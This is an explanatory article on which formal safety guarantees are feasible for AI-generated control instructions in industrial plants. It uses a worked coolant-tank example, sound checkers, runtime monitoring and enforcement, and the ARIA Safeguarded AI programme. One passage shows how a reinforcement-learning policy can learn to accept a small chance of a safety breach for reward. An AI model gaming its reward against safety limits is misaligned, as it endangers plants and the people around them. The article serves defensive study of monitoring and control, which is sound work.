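# Verifying the Safety of AI-Generated Control Instructions in Industrial Optimisation: Which Formal Guarantees Are Feasible

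## AI-generated control instructions and the plants they act on

Refineries, breweries and heating networks run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and computers adjust valves, pumps and heaters in response. Industrial optimisation means choosing those adjustments so that the plant makes the same product with less energy or money. Engineers have long done this with hand-written rules and mathematical models. AI systems now do part of this work, for instance at the chemical producer Evonik Oxeno. *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (Evonik, 2026) describes the company's energy savings.

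A control instruction is any output that changes what a plant does, such as a command to a valve, a new target temperature, a recovery sequence after a fault, or a whole control program. When an AI produces the instruction, someone has to establish that it cannot put the plant in a dangerous state. Testing covers a sample of situations, while formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a precisely stated requirement holds in every situation the stated assumptions allow. How much can be proved depends on the type of AI, where its instructions enter the plant, and what lies between them and the equipment.

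### The layers of plant control

The basic unit is the control loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a setpoint (the target value, such as 75 °C), and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the resulting command. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that engineers often nest these loops, so that one loop supplies the setpoint for another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a cooled reactor with two nested loops. The outer loop measures the reactor temperature and sets the target temperature for the surrounding jacket, and the inner loop brings the jacket to that temperature.

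Many such loops run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the PLC's operation as a repeated scan in which it reads its inputs, runs its program, sends out commands and stores the data it needs for later scans.

Supervisory systems sit above the local controllers. They collect data from the whole site, display it to operators, and send setpoints down. Many plants also have an optimiser above the supervisory system. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual chain, in which a slow calculation finds the economically best operating point, a predictive controller works out how to reach it, and fast local loops carry this out within seconds. The predictive controller needs a plant model, a mathematical description of how the process responds to instructions and disturbances.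 At every step it uses the model to forecast how the plant will behave over the next period under different inputs, and picks the input with the best forecast.

The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that designers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system, so that it still works if that system fails. Engineers grade each of its functions by how rarely it is allowed to fail dangerously. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) states that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems, does not currently cover the use of neural networks in them.

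The simulated acetone plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) shows why the separation matters. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, the automatic rules of the safety system. An operator or an AI may set the reactor pressure between 2.5 and 3.4 bar, and at 4.0 bar an interlock stops the heating and opens the vents. One of the simulator's faults makes the pressure sensor used by the controller read 1.2 bar too low. Suppose the setpoint is 3.0 bar. The controller would close the vent until its sensor showed 3.0 bar, when the true pressure would be 4.2 bar. The interlock acts before then, at 4.0 bar, because it does not rely on the faulty reading. The fault triggers the interlock even though the setpoint is within the permitted range, and Vyas and Mercangöz say explicitly that the setpoint limits do not guarantee a safe course.

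Commands in that plant follow a fixed order of authority. The local controller issues a command, the supervisory layer may alter it through the means available to it, the safety system overrides both, and the equipment then responds as far as it physically can. In another of the simulated faults, the hydrogen vent loses most of its capacity over ten minutes, and an interlock that commands the vent fully open then gets only a fifth of its full capacity.

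### The example tank

A much smaller plant is enough to make the later arguments concrete. A tank holds a liquid that heats up by itself, and a valve admits coolant. Write *T* for the temperature in °C and *u* for the valve opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). Once a minute a controller chooses a new *u*, and over that minute the temperature changes as follows:

*T* (next minute) = *T* (now) + 2 − 5*u* + *w*

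The 2 is the heat from the process and 5*u* is the cooling. The disturbance *w* stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a warmer feed. It can take any value from −0.5 to +0.5 and can change every minute, and the controller does not know it in advance. The disturbance bound, 0.5, is the largest size of *w* that a proof about the tank allows for. The valve setting *u* can change by at most 0.2 a minute, so the valve takes at least five minutes to go from shut to fully open. The safety requirement is that *T* must never exceed 80 °C.

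An AI chooses *u* to save coolant. With no disturbance, an opening of 0.4 holds the temperature steady, since 5 × 0.4 = 2. Integrating the equation over an hour shows that, for the same starting point and disturbances, each extra degree at the end of the hour saves 0.2 "valve-minutes" of coolant, where one valve-minute is a minute with the valve fully open. The way to save coolant is therefore to let the tank run hot, which creates an economic incentive to push the temperature towards its limit.

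Whether the tank can stay below 80 °C depends on the valve opening as well as the temperature. At 79 °C, the tank is already cooling if the valve is half open, but if the valve is shut, the tank is heating and the valve will need minutes to open far enough to stop the heating. The tank's safe set, the combinations of temperature and valve opening from which the limit can be kept indefinitely, therefore excludes some states below 80 °C.

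### Where an AI can enter

The most direct place to use AI is in the feedback loop, where a neural network replaces the controller's formula. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers tuned to data during training. In the tank, the network would take the temperature and the present valve opening as inputs and output the new *u*. Such networks are often trained to imitate a predictive controller, replacing the optimisation it solves at every step with a quick calculation. Fink and colleagues list an example at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where a network approximates the predictive controller of a cooling tower. They also warn that small changes in a network's input, whether from sensor noise or an attacker, can produce unexpected and unsafe outputs.

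Reinforcement learning produces a controller without an expert to imitate. An agent observes the state of the plant, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials, usually in simulation, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the expected total reward. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy reactor as an example. At medium temperature, the action "high coolant" brings the reactor to low temperature nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it at medium. The agent doesn't need to be given these odds, because it learns their effect from experience.

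This procedure does not forbid unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a learner has to try actions to find out what they do, and that penalising unsafe ones does not ensure that the finished policy avoids them. Suppose the tank's reward subtracts 1 for every valve-minute of coolant and 100 for an hour in which the temperature passes 80 °C. A policy that ends the hour five degrees hotter saves one valve-minute, a gain of 1. If it also adds a 0.5% chance of a breach, the expected penalty is only 0.5. The riskier policy therefore scores better, and successful training will favour it. A larger penalty reduces the extra risk that a given coolant saving can outweigh, but does not rule out the trade-off.

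Reinforcement-learning policies can also make higher-level decisions and leave the valves to existing controllers. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Every three minutes it chose among three settings for each of four devices: two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The PLC still sequenced the pumps and valves, and the old rule-based control took over whenever the buffer store left its temperature limits. In a 90-day simulation, the policy cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the real network, it cost slightly more than the old rules (8.6 against 8.3 cents) and fell further short of the required supply temperature (by 3.5 degrees against 1.1). The real runs lasted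 three days each and started from different conditions, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Still, the simulated saving became a small loss on the real network even though the simulator had been calibrated on plant data, and a safety proof that relies on a simulator is subject to the same mismatch.

A third arrangement keeps the optimiser but replaces its plant model with one learned from data. The AI issues no instructions itself, but its errors still affect them. Suppose the learned model of the tank overestimates the coolant's effect, using 6*u* where the true value is 5*u*. The optimiser aims for 79.8 °C and measures the temperature every minute, but never corrects its model. Even with no disturbance, the tank settles at 80.2 °C, because at the steady opening of 0.4 the model forecasts a drop of 0.4 degrees that never happens. A model that starts out accurate can become wrong in this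 way, since wear and damage change how a plant behaves, as *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) notes.

Language models are the newest source of control instructions, which they produce as text. Some stand in for the human operator. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, put one in charge of a simulated chemical plant during upsets. It could change setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures, but it could not write to a valve. The local loops acted every 36 seconds, while the language model's decisions came at least 15 minutes apart. All of this is research in simulation. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, advise with their partners that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety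 decisions" in industrial environments.

Other language models write the PLC program itself, and they make different kinds of mistakes. Kim and colleagues describe a generated program for a gripper that must grip and lift a workpiece. The program commands the gripper to close, waits a fixed time, and then commands the lift. The code runs and the commands are in the right order. But when the gripper closes slowly, though still within its specification, the lift rises without the workpiece, because the program never checks that the gripper is holding it. Someone can read such code line by line and find nothing wrong, because the error lies in how the code and the machine interact.

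### Proof before use, monitoring and blocking during use

These kinds of AI differ in how much stays fixed for examination. A trained network that no longer learns is a fixed function and a finished PLC program is a fixed text, so an engineer can combine either with a plant model and try to prove before installation that the requirement holds. For the tank, that means showing that *T* stays at or below 80 °C from every permitted starting condition and for every sequence of disturbances within the bound. A language model that issues a new command in each emergency produces its commands only once the plant is running, which leaves the engineer no fixed object to analyse in this way beforehand, or at least none small enough.

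Runtime verification and runtime enforcement also belong to that later stage, and people often confuse them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Runtime verification observes a running system and reports when it violates a property, while runtime enforcement changes the system's commands to prevent the violation.

Their example is a car with a faulty cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. Without intervention, the controller's commands eventually bring it closer than that. The enforcer sits between the controller and the car. It delays an early acceleration command by 0.29 seconds, until the gap is wide enough, and later suppresses another. It also inserts two commands that the controller never gave, first to hold the speed and then to slow down. A monitor with the same data would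 have raised an alarm but left the controller's commands unchanged.

Suppose the tank's valve is shut and a runtime monitor raises the alarm at 79.8 °C. The valve can open only to 0.2 in the next minute, so the temperature rises by one degree, plus or minus the disturbance. Even with the most favourable disturbance the tank reaches 80.3 °C, so the alarm is correct but comes too late for anyone to act on it. A component that blocks instructions has to check each proposed *u* before the valve moves, and look far enough ahead to determine whether the valve could still open in time.

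Blocking cannot fully replace monitoring, though, because monitoring can check the assumptions as well as the temperature. If *u* was 0.3 and the tank warmed by 1.2 degrees in a minute, the equation accounts for only 0.5 degrees of that warming. The disturbance must have been 0.7, which is outside the bound, so any proof that relied on the bound no longer applies, even if the temperature is a comfortable 70 °C.

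The blocking component still needs to be proved correct before use, because it is a program with a built-in plant model and disturbance bound, and it can be wrong. But it is usually far smaller than the AI whose instructions it checks, and it can stay the same when the AI changes. Engineers can therefore verify it once, before installation, without having to understand how the AI generates its instructions.

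## What "zero error" can and cannot mean

A promise of "zero error" in an AI-controlled plant can mean any of four things:

- The AI never proposes an unsafe instruction.
- No unsafe instruction gets through to the equipment.
- The modelled plant, which behaves exactly as its equations describe, never enters an unsafe state.
- The real plant never causes harm.

An instruction counts as unsafe here if it could take the plant out of its safe set.

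Even in the example tank, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose an AI proposes to shut the valve when the tank is at 79 °C and the valve is a fifth open. This is an error, because shutting the valve would take the tank to 81 °C within a minute, but if a checker blocks the command, nothing unsafe reaches the valve. Blocking commands is not enough to keep the tank cool, though. If the tank is at 78 °C with the valve shut and the checker rejects every proposal, no unsafe instruction gets through, but the tank reaches 82 °C after two minutes even without any disturbance. Even if the tank stays safe in the model, the real plant may not be safe. If the thermometer reads three degrees low, the real temperature can be 83 °C while every calculation shows 80 °C. The requirement also covers only temperature, so a tank at 60 °C would meet it even if coolant were leaking into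 the product and could hurt someone.

The impossibility results cited against "zero error" mostly concern either the AI's proposals or a procedure that must judge every possible program or plant.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The same limit applies to control code. For any program P, one can write a control program that runs P and, if P finishes, permanently shuts the coolant valve. This control program is dangerous if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that correctly classified every control program as safe or dangerous could therefore also tell whether any given P finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

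Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that always stops and always answers correctly for all programs. An engineer can still prove that one particular program is safe. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a PLC program runs in a fixed amount of memory and so has finitely many states. A computer could in principle check them all, but 300 on/off variables already have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The theorem does not apply to a trained neural network of fixed size either, because the network performs the same finite list of arithmetic steps on every input, but verifying a large one can take impractically long.

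A program runs in discrete steps, while the plant it controls has quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. Engineers call the combination a hybrid system, and the basic safety question about it is reachability: can the system ever get from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one? *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya, 1995) locates the border between systems for which an algorithm can always answer this question and those for which none can. An algorithm exists if each continuous quantity changes independently, at a rate within fixed limits, and restarts from a new value whenever those limits change. Even small extensions make such an algorithm impossible. One example is adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and later resume from the same reading, to a system of ordinary clocks. A counter of a pump's total running hours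 is a stopwatch in this sense, so realistic plants can easily be systems for which no such algorithm exists.

But proving a plant safe seldom requires finding exactly which states it can reach. It requires only a set of states that contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, and that the plant cannot leave. If the tank's valve stays half open, the temperature changes each minute by 2 − 2.5 + *w*, which is never more than zero. The states with the valve half open and the temperature at or below 80 °C therefore form such a set, which completes the proof. Undecidability means that no search method is certain to find a proof for every safe plant, but the proofs that are found are still valid.

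### Limits on the accuracy of language models

Other theorems concern hallucination, meaning language model output that is plausible but wrong. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) number all the language models in some listable class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one answer wrong, and a variation of the construction makes each of them wrong infinitely often.

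The correct answers in this proof are computable, but Xu and colleagues chose them to defeat the models. Nothing suggests that "which valve openings keep the tank at or below 80 °C?", which a pocket calculator can answer, is a question of that kind. Xu and colleagues also give more concrete limits for hard computations. For instance, a model whose running time grows only polynomially with the input cannot correctly list all the strings of length *n* over a two-letter alphabet, because the list doubles with each extra letter. They concede that a model that never answers makes no errors, and that their general theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside knowledge as well as training examples. They advise against automatic use of language models in safety-critical decisions without external aids such as programmed guardrails or human control, which is an argument for having a separate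 checker test the model's output.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that errors on infinitely many inputs can still be very rare. A model could be wrong on every question longer than a million characters, and hardly anyone would notice. They prove that the probability of an error can be made as low as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. This answers Xu and colleagues, but a plant needs a stronger guarantee. At one instruction a minute, an error rate of one in a million still produces an error about every two years. The probability is also an average over typical inputs, whereas a plant is often in most danger in rare situations.

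Statistical results put numbers on the error rate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a lower bound for calibrated models, those whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text they learned from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that

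error rate in producing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous ones) − *δ*

where *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. Birthdays are their standard case. No pattern lets a model infer a stranger's birthday, so it judges badly, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the subtracted fraction is tiny. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A plant's counterpart might be the trip limit of one particular compressor, if nobody can deduce it from the other compressors.

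Kalai and colleagues state that this bound applies only to base models, which have had only their initial training on text. A system made of a database and a calculator would never hallucinate, they note, if it replied "I don't know" to every question that neither could answer. Further training could push models towards such refusals, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose scoring rules with a stated confidence threshold. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure. Such a rule should reduce errors, but it cannot guarantee that any single answer is correct.

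Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even if a model is not calibrated, putting noticeable probability on statements outside its training data means it will very probably also put some on false ones. More data alone does not fix this. The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but plainly false for the tank, where the equation separates safe openings from unsafe ones at temperatures that appear in no record.

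*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) gives the strictest recent results. It studies algorithms that see more and more correct examples from an unknown set and must produce new ones. For every error rate above zero, it constructs a family of sets on which some algorithm achieves that rate and none can do better. But these families are uncountable, meaning that their members cannot all be placed on a numbered list, even an infinite one. Requirements that a computer can check do fit on such a list, because each one is a finite program. For listable families, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors. However, their theorem gives no limit on how long this takes, and an error made before then could cause an accident at a plant.

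*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a second AI trained to catch the errors of the first typically cannot succeed if it learns only from correct statements, but can succeed for every listable family if it also gets labelled errors. The operating records of a well-run plant consist mostly of correct examples, so they are poor training material for such a detector. A plant model can supply the missing bad examples, but it is better used to calculate directly whether an instruction is safe.

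### A checker that may refuse

A checker is sound if it never accepts an instruction that violates the requirement, as long as its assumptions hold. It is complete if it accepts every safe instruction. Rice's theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary programs that is sound, complete and certain to finish. Engineers can keep soundness by giving up completeness. The checker then accepts what it can prove safe and rejects everything else, including any instruction it cannot decide within its time limit. The theorems about language models do not limit this guarantee, because the checker rejects every unsafe instruction, however often the AI produces one.

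A very simple backup rule works for the tank, which is to open the valve at full speed. If the valve starts shut and the disturbance is at its worst, the temperature rises by 1.5 degrees in the first minute and 0.5 in the second, then falls. The rule therefore always keeps the tank at or below 80 °C if it starts at 78 °C or below, whatever the valve's initial position. The checker accepts an opening only if the worst disturbance would leave the tank at 78 °C or below, and the backup rule acts whenever the checker rejects one.

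This checker is sound but incomplete. At 77.8 °C it rejects an opening of 0.4, which could take the tank to 78.3 °C. That opening is safe, because in the next minute the valve could move to 0.6 and the tank would cool even against the worst disturbance. With no disturbance, an AI that runs the tank as hot as this checker permits will settle at 77.5 °C, while an exact checker would permit 79.5 °C. Over an hour that starts at 77.5 °C, the tank uses 24 valve-minutes of coolant with the simple checker and 23.6 with the exact one, a difference of less than 2%. But if another plant's product formed only above 79 °C, the same checker would still be sound and would prevent the plant from making almost any product.

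A checker that rejects every instruction is also sound, just as a language model that always replies "I don't know" makes no factual errors. Soundness alone therefore doesn't show that a checker is good. The designer also has to supply a safe fallback, because the plant keeps running after a rejection, and measure the checker's usefulness. Two good measures are how many safe instructions the checker blocks, which a slower and more exact analysis can estimate afterwards, and how long the plant spends on its fallback. The share of all instructions rejected is a poor measure, because even a perfect checker would reject many instructions from an AI that often proposes unsafe ones. Time on the fallback matters because the tank's backup rule, if it kept running, would soon open the valve fully and cool the tank by about three degrees a minute until production stopped.

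AI can help reduce false rejections without weakening soundness. Finding a proof is often hard while checking one is easy, so the AI can deliver a proof with its controller or instruction, and the checker need only verify it. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes this division of labour, in which AI searches for a proof certificate and the checker stays small and trusted. If the AI's proof is wrong, the checker rejects it, so the error results only in one more rejection.

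### The form of a conditional guarantee

What a sound checker and a fallback can deliver together has a standard form:

*For every permitted starting state, every sequence of AI proposals and every disturbance within the bound: if the listed assumptions hold, the requirement holds at all times.*

Because the statement covers every sequence of AI proposals, we don't have to assume that the AI is accurate or even well-intentioned. For the tank, we need eight assumptions, all about things other than the AI.

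| Assumption about | In the tank |
|---|---|
| Plant model | The temperature follows the equation |
| Disturbance | *w* stays between −0.5 and +0.5 |
| Starting state | The tank is at 78 °C or below when the checker takes over |
| Sensors | The temperature and valve readings are correct |
| Equipment | The valve moves as commanded, and coolant is available |
| Software | The checker and the backup rule run as designed and finish in time |
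| Authority | No instruction reaches the valve by another route |
| Requirement | Harm occurs only above 80 °C |

An engineer can often weaken an assumption by accepting a wider margin. If the thermometer may be wrong by up to one degree, the checker can use a threshold of 77 °C instead of 78 °C, and the guarantee still holds. Some assumptions will still fail occasionally. A breach requires at least one of them to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. If each of the eight assumptions has at most a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, the chance of a breach that year is at most eight in a thousand, whether or not the failures are independent. Estimating the individual probabilities is a separate and harder task.

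*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes this form for AI safety in general. Its definition has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's surroundings respond; a safety specification, which corresponds to the requirement; and a verifier, which produces the guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover the effects that matter for safety and, where feasible, err on the cautious side, but it need not be complete.

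### The dispute over the physical world

Whether such guarantees can extend beyond software is controversial. The physicist Max Tegmark is one of the strongest advocates. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argued for outlawing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, much as countries forbid the sale of drugs without them. As a small example of progress, he described an automated method that extracted the algorithm from a neural network that adds numbers and proved that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

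Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor would not fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk on Mars missions to software. Historically about half of those missions failed, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate to perhaps 40%. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

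Much of Dickson's essay concerns harder cases than a chemical plant. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but welcomes formally verified software tools. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposals were narrower than this, for example a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. In a reply, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote one of the criticised papers with Tegmark, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. Omohundro expects more powerful adversaries and AI that is much better at mathematics within a decade, and therefore considers past practice a weak guide.

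The argument about complexity is much weaker for industrial plants. A guarantee requires only limits that the plant will not exceed, not an exact forecast, and the starting conditions are a handful of readings. The open question is whether those limits can be wide enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful. In the tank, a shut valve can still open in time from temperatures up to 78 °C if the disturbance bound is 0.5, but only up to 70 °C if the bound is 3. Beyond 3, even a fully open valve cannot hold the temperature, so no checker can guarantee anything.

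Dickson's other points apply fully to plants. The heating network in Darmstadt also had a calibrated model, yet a simulated saving turned into a small loss. Dickson also asks how anyone knows that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. If a maintenance crew fits a slower valve to the tank, the proof no longer describes the machine, even though the software is unchanged. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems need continuous physical inspection, which a plant operator could hardly dispute. A guarantee is still worth having under that condition, and Dickson too wants developers to keep verifying the code of AI systems that may soon run power plants and waterworks.

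### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed and first directed, was meant to test the idea in practice by showing AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would work on quantitative guarantees for AI in particular applications.

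The plan then changed twice. In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that paying a team to train specialised ones no longer made sense. The programme would build a broader set of verification tools "instead of narrowly targeting assurance for cyber-physical system control", the kind of control plants need. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director and published a new thesis, which moves £18 million from machine learning to tools and makes cybersecurity the first field of application. The thesis also no longer relies on timely international agreement about gatekeepers, which it describes as unlikely.

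As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total funding. ARIA has dropped the planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, but the existing projects will run to their scheduled end. The only application project the page describes in detail, SAILS, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. It is still laying groundwork and is some distance from a certified controller on a running plant. So far, its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and begun work with industrial partners.

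ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. Neither reason is evidence that guarantees for plants are infeasible, but the change removes what might have been the best public test of them. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists active theoretical work on certificates that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, certified as a single unit. The thesis lists industrial process control as a possible application. Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

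## Limiting what the AI may change

Before anyone tries to prove that an AI's instructions are safe, someone has to decide how much authority the AI gets. It can advise an operator, who makes the change by hand. It can send setpoints to the existing controllers, within fixed limits. Or it can command the valves and motors itself. More authority usually allows larger savings, but it leaves fewer checks between a mistake and the equipment. Companies use "direct control" loosely, often meaning only that no operator approves the instruction, which may still be a setpoint for an ordinary controller.

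### Clamps, rate limits and interlocks

The easiest guarantees to obtain come from simple rules that require no knowledge of the AI. A clamp replaces a value outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted one. A rate limit caps how far a value may move in one step. An interlock overrides the command when a measurement crosses a threshold. Each takes a few lines of code, so an engineer can verify it completely.

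A clamp guarantees that the instruction stays within fixed limits, but this alone does not guarantee that the plant stays safe. In the example tank, no fixed clamp on the valve is both safe and useful. Keeping the valve at least half open ensures that the temperature never rises, but with no disturbance the temperature then falls by half a degree every minute and the AI can never hold it steady. If the clamp lets the valve close as far as 0.4, the AI can hold the temperature steady when there is no disturbance, but at that setting the worst disturbance warms the tank by half a degree a minute.

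An interlock does better because it depends on the temperature. Suppose the AI can set the valve freely, but the interlock opens it at full speed whenever the reading is above 75.5 °C. In the worst case, the reading is exactly 75.5 °C, the AI keeps the valve shut and the disturbance is at its highest. The next readings are 78, 79.5 and 80 °C, and then the tank cools, so the limit of 80 °C holds whatever the AI does.

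The threshold has to be that low because the interlock reacts only to the last reading, not to the AI's next command. With a threshold of 78 °C, the tank could go from 78 to 80.5 °C before the interlock acted. The checker described earlier, which tests each command first, lets the AI run the tank up to 78 °C, so the simpler interlock reduces the operating range by 2.5 degrees. The engineer still needs the plant model and the disturbance bound to choose the threshold, but only once, on paper.

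### Advice to an operator

Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS system, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, only gives advice. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios with a physical model checked against plant data, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. One application is the production of 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. A dashboard recommends an efficient way to run the separation, and the operator decides. In November 2026 Evonik reported about 6% less steam for the same output and over 8.8% less CO₂ from the first applications, with a long-term potential of 9 to 18%. The savings come partly from looking for operating points closer to the product's quality limits. Operators of such plants usually stay well clear of those limits, which uses extra energy.

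If the AI only advises the operator, every layer below the operator stays unchanged. The AI can cause only what an operator could already have caused by mistake, and the plant's alarms and interlocks exist partly to catch such mistakes. But engineers designed those protections for occasional human errors. An optimiser that recommends running slightly hotter every day brings the plant close to its limits far more often, so the plant relies more on its interlocks.

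Approval is also a weaker check than it looks, because an operator who has accepted a thousand good recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies warn that relying on AI can reduce operators' awareness of the plant and erode the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

Limiting the AI to advice makes control slower and takes up operators' time. In 2016, Google introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators learned useful new practices from it but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked for the savings without the manual work. For the tank, one recommendation a minute would mean 1,440 decisions a day, too many for anyone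 to review carefully. Advice suits less frequent decisions, such as choosing an operating point that stays the same for hours.

*Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (MIT Technology Review Insights, 2026), an article produced with the industrial software company AVEVA, reports that AVEVA's product chief, Rob McGreevy, expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, repetitive tasks. Operators would spend less time approving individual actions and more time setting the limits within which an AI may act.

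### Setpoints within limits

When the AI sends setpoints, the local controllers still make the fast adjustments needed to hold them, and a clamp can keep each setpoint inside a range that the engineers consider safe. However, a sequence of permitted setpoints can be unsafe even if each of them is safe to hold.

Suppose the AI chooses the tank's setpoint. Each minute, a local controller picks the valve opening that would bring the tank to the setpoint by the next reading if there were no disturbance, or the closest opening the valve's speed allows. Clamping the setpoint at 79 °C is not enough to keep the tank safe, even though a tank held at 74 or 79 °C never rises more than 0.5 °C above its setpoint. If the AI raises the setpoint from 74 to 79 °C in one step, the controller shuts the valve to warm the tank quickly. With no disturbance for two minutes and the worst one after that, the readings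 are 75, 77, 79.5, 81 and 81.5 °C. The tank overshoots because the valve is still shut when it reaches the new setpoint and cannot open in time.

A rate limit solves the problem for this particular move. If the setpoint can rise by only 0.1 °C a minute, the change takes 50 minutes and the tank stays below 80 °C under any disturbance within the bound. The limit should apply only to increases, because limiting decreases would also slow corrections.

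Lowering the clamp to 77.5 °C gives a guarantee for every sequence of setpoints. At each minute, either the controller can aim for 77.5 °C or less, which keeps the next reading at or below 78 °C, or the valve is already opening at full speed. The second case is the earlier backup rule, which is enough from 78 °C or below. Lowering the clamp by 1.5 degrees uses at most 0.3 more valve-minutes of coolant in an hour, about 1% of what the tank uses. However, the proof relies on the local controller's formula, so anyone who retunes that controller has to repeat the proof.

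Google's second system, which Gamble and Gao describe, worked in this supervised way without needing an operator's approval. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of cooling actions would affect energy use. The software dropped actions with uncertain predictions and checked the rest against the operators' list of constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against separate constraints. A violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. The engineers kept the AI to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months, measured against the sites' past performance.

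Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted that approach to two commercial sites and tested it more carefully. The AI and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The comparison left out the two hours after each handover and matched hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The cooling systems used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other.

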